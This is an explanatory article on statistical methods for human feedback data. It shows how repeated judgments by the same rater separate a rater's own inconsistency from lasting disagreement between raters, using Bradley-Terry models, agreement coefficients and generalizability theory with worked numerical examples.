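# Repeated-measures designs for separating within-rater and between-rater variation in human feedback

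## What is human feedback, and what does a single label mix together?

Human feedback in machine learning consists of people's judgments about a model's outputs, which developers use to train or evaluate the model. For example, a person might pick the better of two answers to a question, or rate a single answer four out of five. Most projects collect each judgment only once, so their data mix people's own inconsistency with lasting disagreement between people. A repeated-measures design helps separate the two by asking the same person to make the same judgment again later.

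A *rater* is the person who judges (also called an annotator, labeler or judge). An *item* is what the rater judges, either a single response or a prompt with two responses to compare. An *occasion* is the time when the rater makes the judgment.

### How judgments train a model

Raters mostly give either ratings or pairwise comparisons. A rating scores one response, often from 1 to 5. A pairwise comparison asks which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and sometimes by how much. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other, and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Some chat interfaces ask only for a thumbs up or down. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course that almost everyone reduces comparisons to a winner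 and a loser for training and keeps any ratings separately.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used raters' labels to train InstructGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a language model that predicts text, and fine-tuned it on example answers written by raters. Raters then ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and these rankings were used to train a reward model. This second model takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which should be higher for responses that raters would prefer. In the last step, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This step uses the reward model's scores instead of new judgments from raters, and any confusion in the raters' labels can carry over into those scores.

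To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of responses a and b, and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a rater picks a over b depends only on a's score minus b's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the chance unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the formula a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. The formula gives each response one score and has no term for who was judging or when, a simplification that matters a great deal for what follows.

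### What can move one judgment

Developers usually hope a label will capture the quality of the item. Quality influences the label more when the responses differ more in quality. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers who compared summaries agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

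Raters also differ in general leniency. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of emotionally expressive text in several languages, three raters scored the same outputs and gave average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. A 4 from the strictest rater means something different from a 4 from the most generous. Comparisons largely avoid this problem, because a rater's leniency affects both responses equally. They may have other advantages too. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that raters agreed more on direct comparisons of images than on comparisons inferred from each rater's own ratings. Leniency can't explain this difference, because inferring a comparison from one person's ratings already cancels that person's leniency.

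Comparisons do not remove a rater's particular taste, meaning a liking for an item that other raters don't share. The three raters in *Two Emojis of Difference* scored eight systems and differed in their taste for whole systems, so which systems scored well depended heavily on the rater. Once the analysis treated the raters as a sample from a larger population, the differences between systems were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.76). Taste for a particular response is harder to see because each rater scored each response only once, which leaves that taste mixed with passing influences in the leftover variation.

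A label also depends on when the rater gives it. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored a set of images again after six months. Most of the changed scores moved by a single level, and the researchers attributed the changes to the rater becoming more sensitive to errors in how the images represented their subjects. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one person and a reading of selected examples. Within a single session, the order of the responses can also matter. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares text and audio preferences, reports that varying this order evens out order effects in the average but increases disagreement between individuals.

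Finally, raters are sometimes careless. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of picking the worse response shrinks toward zero as the gap in scores grows, but an inattentive rater can pick the worse response no matter how large the gap is. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the formula to learn rewards from people's choices between short video clips, and added a constant chance of error to allow for such mistakes.

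Hesitation can look like carelessness in the final data. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read before choosing between two responses. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the responses more often. The researchers interpreted this switching as a sign of indecision, and it also shows that the raters were at least looking at both responses.

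Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, divide this list into "noise", which is disagreement caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and "signal", which is disagreement caused by raters' beliefs and experiences. They suggest using the kind of task to decide which to expect. For example, counting words should produce one right answer, unlike identifying sexist language. This is sensible advice for planning a study, but it isn't enough to classify individual labels because, as they acknowledge, subjective tasks also contain plenty of noise.

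### One response pair, five raters

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to turn down a wedding invitation. Response A is short and blunt, and response B is long and warm. Five raters each compare them once. Three pick A and two pick B.

The responses may be about equally good, with no rater holding a firm view. Five coin flips split three to two, one way or the other, in 20 of 32 cases, so indifference would often produce this result. In that case, several raters would probably switch if asked again next week. Alternatively, three raters may always prefer brevity in such messages and two may always prefer warmth, in which case all five would repeat their choices. It is also possible that all five would favor A on a careful reading but two were rushing, or that the two who picked B had just read a string of curt replies and were tired of them.

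The recorded data are the same in every case, with three labels for A and two for B. A Bradley-Terry model that fits this pair exactly gives A a 60% chance of winning and a lead of about 0.41 points, whichever explanation is true. But a developer would need to clean up rushed labels, whereas two groups with firm opposing preferences might be better served by two different answers.

Adding more raters, with a split of 300 to 200 for example, would make the estimate of the 60% more precise, but it would not show whether the raters are wavering or firmly disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that one anonymous label per rater cannot separate the two.

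In a small study for *CounselPlex* (2026), five raters each compared the same 20 pairs of spoken responses from two counseling models. A design like this, where every rater judges every item, is called crossed. Leaving out ties, one rater favored the CounselPlex model 72% of the time and another 55%. The two may have different tastes, but with so few pairs, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

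Larger projects often deal with the ambiguity by discarding the items that show it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, each with three to five independent raters. For each item, they kept the three judgments closest to one another and dropped the item if even those lay more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3, reasoning that the task was either too subjective or one where raters had missed something important. The labels don't show which of these very different explanations applies.

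### Measuring agreement

*Within-rater variation* is how much one rater's judgments of the same item change from one occasion to another. *Between-rater variation* is how much raters differ from each other in lasting ways, either in how high they rate overall or in which items they favor. The matching measures are *self-agreement* (also called intra-rater or test-retest agreement), which is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same item twice, and *between-rater agreement*, which is how often two raters give the same answer to the same item.

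Agreement between raters reflects both between-rater and within-rater variation. Two raters may give different answers because they hold different views, or because one of them was wavering that day. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how much of the remaining 27.4% was lasting disagreement.

Percentage agreement, the simplest measure, is the number of matching answers divided by the number of items. Its weakness is that some answers match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters label the same items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, gives the formula as

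κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two raters check the same 100 responses. Each flags 10 as harmful, but only 4 responses are flagged by both. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither flagged, so P_o is 0.88. By chance they would both flag 1% of responses (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so P_e is 0.82. Kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33. Agreement is 88% mostly because harmful responses are rare.

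Krippendorff's alpha is instead based on disagreement. To calculate it, an analyst divides the disagreement found in the labels (D_o) by the amount that chance alone would produce (D_e) and subtracts the result from 1, so α = 1 − D_o / D_e. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on a rating scale it can treat a difference of three points as worse than a difference of one. It also falls when some raters are more lenient than others, which ordinary correlation ignores. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the correlations between pairs of raters were about 0.17, while alpha was only 0.014.

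The same formulas can measure self-agreement, with a rater's first and second answers taking the place of two people's. In either use, filtering the data beforehand can raise the score. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa (a version that gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.89, which they attribute partly to having removed outlying judgments and high-disagreement items.

### What counts as a repeat

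There are several easily confused ways to collect extra labels. When many raters judge an item once each, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, the labels measure how much raters agree with each other, but not whether a rater would give the same answer twice.

One rater can also judge many different items. This was the usual arrangement for InstructGPT, where most comparisons had only one rater each "for cost reasons". A rater who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons in one sitting, but each pair appears only once, so the ranking can't show whether the rater would make the same choices again.

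To separate within-rater from between-rater variation, the same rater must judge the same item on more than one occasion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters returned after three days and compared the same pairs of responses to the same queries, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers had stored the original responses, which is essential because a rater who sees newly generated responses is judging a new item.

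Such repeats are common in fields like physiotherapy and speech pathology but very rare in research on language technology. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of computational linguistics papers, and found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported self-agreement. Over half of those 56 were about machine translation. As they acknowledge, many of the 80,000 involve no human labels, so the share among papers that could have reported self-agreement must be higher. The search dates from September 2022, before most of today's feedback datasets for chatbots existed.

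Fifteen of the 56 papers don't give enough detail to work out how long raters waited before the second judgment. In most of the others, the repeat came within the same session, when a rater might remember the first answer. When the papers gave a reason for collecting repeats, it was usually to check quality or consistency. None of the 56 considered that a rater's inconsistency might be valid or informative.

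## What do two judgments from the same rater reveal that one judgment cannot?

A second answer from the same rater lets researchers measure how much of the disagreement about an item is lasting. If raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, they have no lasting differences on that item. If they never change their own answers, all of their disagreement is lasting. Saravanan and colleagues derive an exact result from this idea for two-way choices.

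### What single labels pin down

A choice of response A counts as +1 and a choice of response B as −1. Each rater has a type z, which stands for anything stable about the rater that affects the answer, such as values, taste in style or how they read the instructions. Let m(z) be the average answer a rater of type z would give to this item over many occasions. The chance that the rater picks A is (1 + m) / 2, so a rater with m = 1 always picks A, one with m = −1 always picks B, and one with m = 0 picks each half the time.

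Two numbers then describe how a population of raters responds to the item:

μ = E[m(z)]

τ = Var[m(z)] = E[m(z)²] − μ²

E and Var are the average and variance over raters. The overall lean toward A or B is μ. Persistent disagreement is τ, the variance of the raters' long-run averages m, not of the labels. The value of τ runs from 0, when all raters have the same m, to 1, when half always pick A and half always pick B.

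If many raters each give one anonymous label, the chance that a label favors A is the average of (1 + m) / 2 over raters, which is (1 + μ) / 2. A label has only two possible values, so this chance fully determines its distribution, and τ does not affect it. Two populations with the same μ but different values of τ therefore produce the same distribution of data, however many raters take part. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that if a test uses these labels to guess which population they came from, its two error rates add up to exactly 1, as they would for a coin flip. At least one of the error rates is therefore 50% or higher.

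This agrees with a broader result. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that pairwise comparison data encode the probability of preferring one response over another for a given prompt, whatever process produced the choices.

### What a repeat adds

Let Y1 and Y2 be one rater's answers to the same item on two occasions. Their product is +1 if the answers match and −1 if they differ. If the two answers are independent once the rater's type is fixed, the average product for a rater of type z is m(z) × m(z), or m(z)². Averaging over raters gives E[Y1·Y2] = E[m(z)²] = μ² + τ, and therefore:

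τ = E[Y1·Y2] − μ²

The right-hand side is the covariance between the two answers. A passing mood on one occasion is unrelated to a passing mood on the other, so moods cancel out of the average product and leave only the rater's type, which both answers share.

The same result takes a more practical form in terms of disagreement. Because the product is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the chance of a mismatch is one minus the average product, divided by two. Two different raters answer independently, so their average product is μ². This gives:

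Disagreement between two raters = (1 − μ²) / 2

Disagreement of a rater with themselves = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves τ/2, so an analyst can estimate τ by doubling the measured difference. This doesn't require a reward model or the Bradley-Terry formula. A separate set of single labels is also unnecessary, because a study in which every rater answers twice also allows comparisons between different raters.

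The algebra also splits the variance of a label in two. A label coded ±1 with mean μ has variance 1 − μ², and the answers of a single rater have variance 1 − m². Together:

1 − μ² = τ + E[1 − m(z)²]

The first term on the right is between-rater variation. The second is within-rater variation, which equals twice the rate at which raters disagree with themselves.

This all depends on a rater's type staying the same from one occasion to the next, and on the two answers being independent given that type. A rater who remembers the first answer and copies it violates independence, which inflates the estimate of τ. If the repeated and single labels come from different groups of raters, the groups must also be alike, because the formula takes E[Y1·Y2] from the first group and μ from the second.

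### An example with 60% choosing A

Suppose a very large number of raters compare the two wedding-invitation replies from the earlier example, and 60% choose A. Then μ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the variance of a label is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and two randomly chosen raters disagree 48% of the time. The table shows what could happen if every rater answered again.

| Population of raters | A both times | B both times | Changed answer | τ | Within-rater variation |
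|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 36% | 16% | 48% | 0 | 0.96 |
| Some raters firm, others wavering | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.96 | 0 |

All three populations produce the same 60/40 split on any one occasion. In the first, raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, so the gap between the two rates is zero. In the second, 20% of raters change their answer, so the gap is 28 percentage points and τ is 0.56. In the third, nobody changes an answer, so the full 48% disagreement between raters is lasting.

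More than half of the raters in the first population repeat their answer, even though no rater differs from the others in any lasting way. A matching pair of answers is therefore weak evidence that a particular rater holds a firm view. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives a similar example with coins. If someone flips each of many coins twice, and the four possible results (two heads, two tails, and one of each in either order) come up equally often, then nearly all the coins must be close to fair, including the ones that landed heads twice.

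### What two answers leave open

The middle row of the table fits more than one population. Perhaps 40% of raters always pick A, 20% always pick B, and the remaining 40% flip a coin. Or perhaps about 63% lean toward A and 37% toward B, and all raters pick their favored response 89% of the time. Both populations produce the same percentages in the table.

This is because two answers per rater determine only the averages of m and m². Tian and colleagues prove more generally that t observations of each unit give information about only the first t moments (the averages of m, m² and so on up to the t-th power). Even with unlimited units, the error in recovering the full distribution shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. A third answer would in principle separate the two populations above, but only slightly, since 45% of raters would pick A three times in one and 44% in the other. A study with two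 answers per rater can therefore measure how much lasting disagreement there is, but it can't show whether that disagreement comes from firm camps or milder leanings.

Two answers also reveal little about how strongly raters feel, which matters when choosing the response or model that people value most on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing a response levels off as the preference for it grows, so a very strong preference adds few extra votes. Suppose 70% of raters score A one point above B, and 30% score B three points above A. A wins about 53% of comparisons, but B's average score is 0.2 points higher. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences when raters differ, as others had observed earlier.

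Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats would solve this problem when models are ranked by their average value across users and tasks. They assume that each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with a known level of randomness, and that repeats are independent. The number of repeats needed for each user and task then grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between any two models, so halving the gap adds a roughly constant number of repeats. The obvious method, which estimates each user's preference within its allowed range and then averages, needs far more, on the order of 1/Δ². Cutting off estimates at the edge of the range biases them, and averaging over more users doesn't remove the bias. They also give a method that randomly varies the number of repeats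 and needs only a constant number on average, though it occasionally needs many. Estimating τ requires much less, since two answers are enough and there is no need to assume a formula for how users choose.

### Ties hidden by a forced choice

A rater may have no preference between two responses, find them impossible to compare, or not want to answer. If the interface offers only A and B, the rater has to pick one anyway. Saravanan and colleagues allow for this by giving each rater an underlying answer of +1, 0 or −1, where 0 covers all these cases. They write α for the share of underlying answers that are 0, and assume that a rater whose underlying answer is 0 picks A or B with equal probability.

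Three different populations of raters could each produce a 50/50 split between A and B. In the first, raters have a real preference each time, but it varies at random from one occasion to the next. In the second, half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. In the third, raters never have a preference and guess. Asking each rater twice identifies the second population, because its members never change their answers, while members of the other two change theirs half the time. Repeated judgments don't distinguish varying preferences from guesses, but an "abstain" button does, because guessers would always press it and raters with preferences never would. The button alone doesn't distinguish firm preferences from varying ones, so an analyst needs both repeats and the button to tell all three populations apart.

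*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, draws a related distinction between shared indifference, where raters all choose "tie", and disagreement among raters.

Repeats do limit α, the share of underlying answers that are ties. It can't exceed 1 − |μ| or 1 − μ² − τ, and the second of these is twice the self-disagreement rate. In the 60/40 example, up to 80% of the underlying answers could be ties when τ is 0 and up to 40% when τ is 0.56. None could be ties when τ is 0.96, because raters who never change their answers can't be guessing at random.

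Ties are common when raters can report them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 18% of the judgments that passed quality checks (148 of 821) were "about the same". On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a median tie rate of 21.1% for closely matched pairs of models. Ties become less frequent as the gap between the models widens (correlation −0.575), so a forced choice hides the most ties when the vote is close, which is also when the vote has the most possible explanations.

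Assuming that raters with no preference guess fairly makes forced choice look better than it is. Suppose 40% of raters firmly prefer A, 40% firmly prefer B, and the other 20% have no preference but always click the first response, which happens to be A. The labels split 60/40 even though the preferences are balanced. Nobody changes an answer on the second occasion, so the formula gives τ = 0.96, while the true value is 0.8. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when the bias in these guesses is unknown, single labels don't even determine μ.

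A single abstain button does not distinguish ties from refusals or incomparable responses, so an analyst who cares about the difference needs to offer separate options. If the button is available on both occasions, the analyst can also see whether the same raters keep abstaining and whether those who abstain more also lean toward one response.

### Choosing what to do about disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues propose a decision rule with separate thresholds for α and τ. If α is above its threshold, the developer should ask further questions or hold off on a decision. If α is low but τ is high, the developer should personalize, giving different raters different responses. If both are low, the developer should "denoise", treating the disagreement as random variation and averaging it away. They check α first because they consider it more cautious to collect better feedback before choosing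 either of the other actions.

In the 60/40 example with thresholds of 0.15, repeats alone would determine the right action in the firmly divided case. There τ is 0.96 and α must be zero, so under the rule, the right action is to personalize. Repeats alone would not be enough when τ is 0.56, because α could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and the right action might be to personalize or to ask more questions.

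To test the rule, the researchers simulated 360 items, with 120 for each action. Both thresholds were 0.15. Items to denoise had τ and α of 0.02, items to personalize had τ of 0.35, and items needing further questions had α of 0.35. All three groups had the same set of μ values, so single labels could not distinguish them. Each item had 512 single labels, 2 to 64 repeat pairs, and as many labels with an abstain option as repeat pairs.

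With single labels only, the analysis defaulted to "denoise" for every item and was right a third of the time. With repeats added, it identified the items to personalize, but hidden ties still looked like noise. With the abstain option instead of repeats, it identified the hidden ties but confused lasting disagreement with noise. It reliably recovered all three actions only when it had both repeats and the abstain option.

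The researchers generated the simulation's answers from their own model and used no human data, so every simulated rater had a stable type and gave independent repeat answers. The simulation therefore confirms that the method works when these assumptions hold, but it doesn't test how closely real raters meet them.

A high τ is also not enough to justify personalizing the model, because repeated judgments can show that a disagreement lasts but not why. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be a stable nuisance, such as raters reading the instructions differently. If some raters take "better" to mean "more accurate" and others take it to mean "more polite", clearer instructions would be a better remedy than two versions of the model.

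### Why one item is rarely enough

Estimating τ for a single item takes many raters. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any item's true τ or α and the threshold for it, |Q| the number of items, and δ the acceptable chance of choosing the wrong action for at least one item. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the following number of repeat pairs per item is sufficient, along with enough of the other labels:

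n_R ≥ (32 / Γ²) · log(6|Q| / δ)

The logarithm is natural. The 32 becomes 128 for single labels and 2 for labels with an abstain option. With one item, Γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the bounds require about 3,830 repeat pairs, 15,320 single labels or 240 labels with an abstain option. Halving Γ multiplies each number by four, whereas adding items has only a small effect. The abstain option requires far fewer labels because α is the share of raters who use it.

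These worst-case figures guarantee success for any population of raters, because the proof assumes only that each measurement lies within fixed limits. An exact formula from the same paper gives a better idea of ordinary cases. The average product from n_R pairs has variance (1 − (μ² + τ)²) / n_R, which is 0.64 / n_R in the middle row of the table. By the usual normal approximation, about 62 pairs would then be enough to estimate τ to within 0.2, 95% of the time, if μ is already well known. That is far fewer than 3,830, but 62 people would still have to judge the same item twice.

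Small samples also bias the simple estimate of τ. Squaring an estimated μ gives too large a number on average, so with n_B single labels the estimate of τ is too low by an average of (1 − μ²) / n_B. With five labels and μ = 0.2, that is 0.19. Counting disagreements between pairs of raters avoids this bias. If five raters split three to two, six of the ten pairs disagree, which is a rate of 60%, while plugging μ = 0.2 into the formula gives 48%.

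Analysts usually pool items to avoid needing many repeats on each one. The mean disagreement gap over a thousand items equals half their mean τ. A thousand repeats spread over a thousand items would measure average self-disagreement to within about three percentage points, as long as no rater supplies too many of them. Each item also needs at least two raters, and the comparison between raters must be made item by item. An analyst who used one overall μ for the whole dataset would count differences in quality between items as persistent disagreement between raters.

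In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each participant judged responses to their own queries, so no item had a second rater. The study's 68% self-agreement therefore can't be compared with agreement between raters, and its repeated judgments can't be used to estimate τ, either for any single item or on average.

Researchers who study perception have long pooled repeats in a similar way. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, a study of how people tell words from non-words, uses their "two-pass" method. A person responds to a series of trials twice, often in a different order the second time. Researchers then use the shares of matching and correct responses over the whole series to help estimate how much that person's judgments vary at random.

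Pooling hides differences between individual items. An average τ of 0.5 could mean moderate lasting disagreement on every item, or complete division on half the items and none on the rest. Grouping similar items recovers some of this detail. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, participants rated faces twice on several traits, and the researchers used correlations to measure agreement on each trait separately. For the gender of unfamiliar faces, raters' two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 on average, and different raters' ratings correlated at 0.79, so most of the stable variation was shared across raters. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Raters were less consistent about dominance, but inconsistency alone can't explain how much they differed from one another.

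## How can the variation in ratings be divided into its sources?

Ratings on a scale allow a finer analysis than two-way choices. If raters score the same items more than once, an analyst can also split lasting disagreement between raters into leniency and taste, and compare both with the differences between items. The usual method is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963 for psychological and educational tests.

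Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a single random error term. Generalizability theory divides that error into its sources, as Brennan (2003) explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*. His running example is a writing test, where a score depends on the student, the essay question, the rater and their combinations. In human feedback, items take the place of students. An analyst first estimates the variance components, which are the amounts of variance in ratings that come from each source. The analyst then uses them to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with more raters. Brennan calls this second step a decision study.

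### What goes into one rating

For items, raters and repeats, the model is:

rating = mean + item + rater + rater-by-item + residual

The item term is the gap between an item's average rating, over all raters and occasions, and the overall mean. The rater term is the gap between a rater's average over all items and the overall mean, so it measures leniency. The rater-by-item term measures taste, which is what remains of a rater's long-run average for one item after subtracting the overall mean, the item term and the rater term. The residual is the difference between a rater's rating of an item on one occasion and that long-run average.

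Suppose ratings average 3 overall and one response averages 4. We would expect a strict rater, who usually scores half a point below everyone else, to give it 3.5. This rater also dislikes the response's jokes, which lowers their long-run average for it by another half point, to 3. Today the rater is in a good mood and gives it a 4. The four terms are +1 for the response, −0.5 for the rater's strictness, −0.5 for the rater's dislike of the jokes, and +1 for today's mood.

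Leniency and taste are easy to confuse. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* gives an example in which one person rates three images 1, 2 and 3, and another rates the same images 5, 6 and 7. Their ratings are four points apart on every image, but they rank the images identically, so the whole difference is one of leniency and belongs to the rater term.

The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of a single rating:

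total variance = σ²_I + σ²_R + σ²_RI + σ²_E

The subscripts stand for item, rater, rater-by-item and residual. Within-rater variation is σ²_E. On average, between-rater variation on an item is σ²_R + σ²_RI, which corresponds to τ for two-way choices. The theory assumes that the items and raters are random samples from very large populations, which Brennan admits is rarely true in practice. It doesn't require ratings to follow a bell curve.

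### Why the last two terms need a repeat

If each rater judges each item once, every rating contains the sum of one rater-by-item term and one residual. In the example above, the rater gave a 4 where leniency and the item's quality predicted 3.5. The extra half point could come from a lasting fondness for the response, a passing good mood, or a very good mood that outweighed a lasting dislike. As with two-way choices, adding raters or items doesn't separate the two terms.

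Even a very large study can have this problem. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyzes 14,400 automated essay scores, but there is only one for each combination of 300 people, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring components, so the analysis has to treat the four-way interaction as part of the residual. Collecting several kinds of score doesn't solve the problem either. In Song, Lee and Jiao's (2025) *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, each human or AI rater gave every essay an overall score and three scores for particular qualities. These four scores measure different things, so none is a repeat of another.

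When a rater judges the same item twice, the mean, item, rater and rater-by-item terms are the same both times. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels them and leaves only the difference between the two residuals. If the residuals are independent, the average squared difference is 2σ²_E, so half of it estimates σ²_E. Subtracting this estimate from the combined rater-by-item and residual variance gives the rater-by-item component.

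### From mean squares to variance components

In a balanced crossed design, analysts usually divide the variation using mean squares. The mean square for items is the variance of the items' average ratings, multiplied by the number of ratings per item. It reflects real differences between items, but also some taste and inconsistency that didn't average out. The formulas below show how much each source is expected to contribute, with n_i items, n_r raters and n judgments of each item by each rater. The University of New Hampshire's *EMS Rules* explains how to write such formulas for other designs.

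The last two columns give an example in which 20 raters each judge 50 items twice, for 2,000 ratings in all.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | Observed mean square | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | n_i − 1 = 49 | σ²_E + nσ²_RI + n·n_r·σ²_I | 25.1 | 0.6 |
| Rater | n_r − 1 = 19 | σ²_E + nσ²_RI + n·n_i·σ²_R | 11.1 | 0.1 |
| Rater-by-item | (n_i − 1)(n_r − 1) = 931 | σ²_E + nσ²_RI | 1.1 | 0.3 |
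| Residual | n_i·n_r·(n − 1) = 1,000 | σ²_E | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To find the components, the analyst works up from the bottom row:

σ²_E = 0.5

σ²_RI = (1.1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.3

σ²_R = (11.1 − 1.1) / (2 × 50) = 0.1

σ²_I = (25.1 − 1.1) / (2 × 20) = 0.6

The total variation is 1.5. Differences between items account for 40% of it, leniency for 7%, taste for 20% and inconsistency for 33%. On a typical item, raters differ from their own earlier answers (0.5) slightly more than they differ from one another in lasting ways (0.4 for leniency and taste together). If the same raters had judged each item only once, taste and inconsistency would have appeared as a combined 0.8, with no way to tell how much came from each.

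If all the terms follow normal distributions, the standard error is about 0.13 for the item component and 0.03 for the rater-by-item component. The item component is estimated less precisely because the study has only 50 items, despite its 2,000 ratings. More ratings of the same items would barely reduce that standard error.

Subtracting mean squares can also give a negative estimate, although a variance can't be negative. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*. A small negative value typically means the true component is close to zero or the study was too small to measure it.

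### Correlations and the reliability of averages

The components also predict how strongly two sets of ratings should correlate across items. Two raters share only the item term, while one rater on two occasions also shares the rater-by-item term:

Between-rater correlation = σ²_I / (σ²_I + σ²_RI + σ²_E) = 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43

Self-correlation = (σ²_I + σ²_RI) / (σ²_I + σ²_RI + σ²_E) = 0.9 / 1.4 = 0.64

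Neither formula includes leniency, because adding a constant to all of one person's ratings doesn't change a correlation. The two results differ only because of taste. In Brennan's terms, the self-correlation treats the rater as fixed, so the rater's taste counts as part of what the rating is meant to measure. The between-rater correlation treats the rater as one of many who could have given the ratings, which makes taste a source of error.

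Most projects average several raters' scores. The reliability of these averages for ranking items is the generalizability coefficient, written Eρ²:

Eρ² = σ²_I / (σ²_I + σ²_RI / n_r + σ²_E / (n·n_r))

n_r and n are the numbers planned for the new design, which can differ from those in the original study. With five raters judging once, Eρ² is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.06 + 0.10), or 0.79. If the five raters judge twice, it rises to 0.85. Ten raters judging once give 0.88, with the same number of judgments per item as five raters judging twice.

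Adding raters works better than repeating judgments because it averages out differences in taste as well as inconsistency. Repeats average out only inconsistency, so even if the five raters repeated their judgments indefinitely, their particular tastes would remain and Eρ² would not pass 0.91. This comparison leaves out the cost of using ten raters.

An analyst with only one judgment per rater and item can still predict the results for five or ten raters judging once, because those designs divide the combined 0.8 by the number of raters. Predicting how much repeated judgments would help requires separate figures for taste and inconsistency. Without them, the prediction for five raters judging twice could be anywhere from 0.79, if the 0.8 were all taste, to 0.88, if it were all inconsistency.

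The Spearman-Brown formula, a common shortcut in testing, does not make this distinction. It predicts that doubling the number of observations changes a reliability of r to 2r / (1 + r), or from 0.79 to 0.88 in this example. That is correct when five raters are increased to ten, but too high when the same five raters judge twice. Brennan gives a similar case from a science assessment in California, where students each did five practical tasks. Reliability was 0.70 with one rater, and Spearman-Brown would predict 0.82 with two, but the actual estimate was 0.72. Most of the error came from students doing well on some tasks and badly on others, which adding a second rater does not average out.

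### Ranking items and scoring them

Leniency doesn't affect a ranking if the same raters judge every item, because it shifts all the averages equally. It does matter if a developer wants to discard every response that averages below 3, since a strict panel would discard more of them. For such absolute decisions, Brennan recommends the index of dependability, Φ, which counts leniency as error:

Φ = σ²_I / (σ²_I + σ²_R / n_r + σ²_RI / n_r + σ²_E / (n·n_r))

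| Design | Eρ² (ranking) | Φ (absolute scores) |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Five raters, once | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Five raters, twice | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Ten raters, once | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The two coefficients are close here because leniency accounts for little of the variation. They would be much further apart for the raters in *Two Emojis of Difference*, who differed far more in leniency.

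Many papers report the same quantities as intraclass correlations. An intraclass correlation is the share of variance that comes from the things being measured. The "consistency" version ignores differences in rater leniency, like Eρ², while the "absolute agreement" version counts them as error, like Φ. Either can describe a single rating or an average of several. Readers can't interpret an intraclass correlation unless the paper names the version, since the same data might give 0.40 or 0.88.

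Cronbach's alpha, probably the most common of these measures, is the consistency version for an average. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* warns that researchers often mistake a high alpha for strong agreement between individuals. If pairs of raters correlate at only 0.10, the average of 80 raters has an alpha of 0.90, so the average is reliable even though it is a poor guide to what any one rater thinks.

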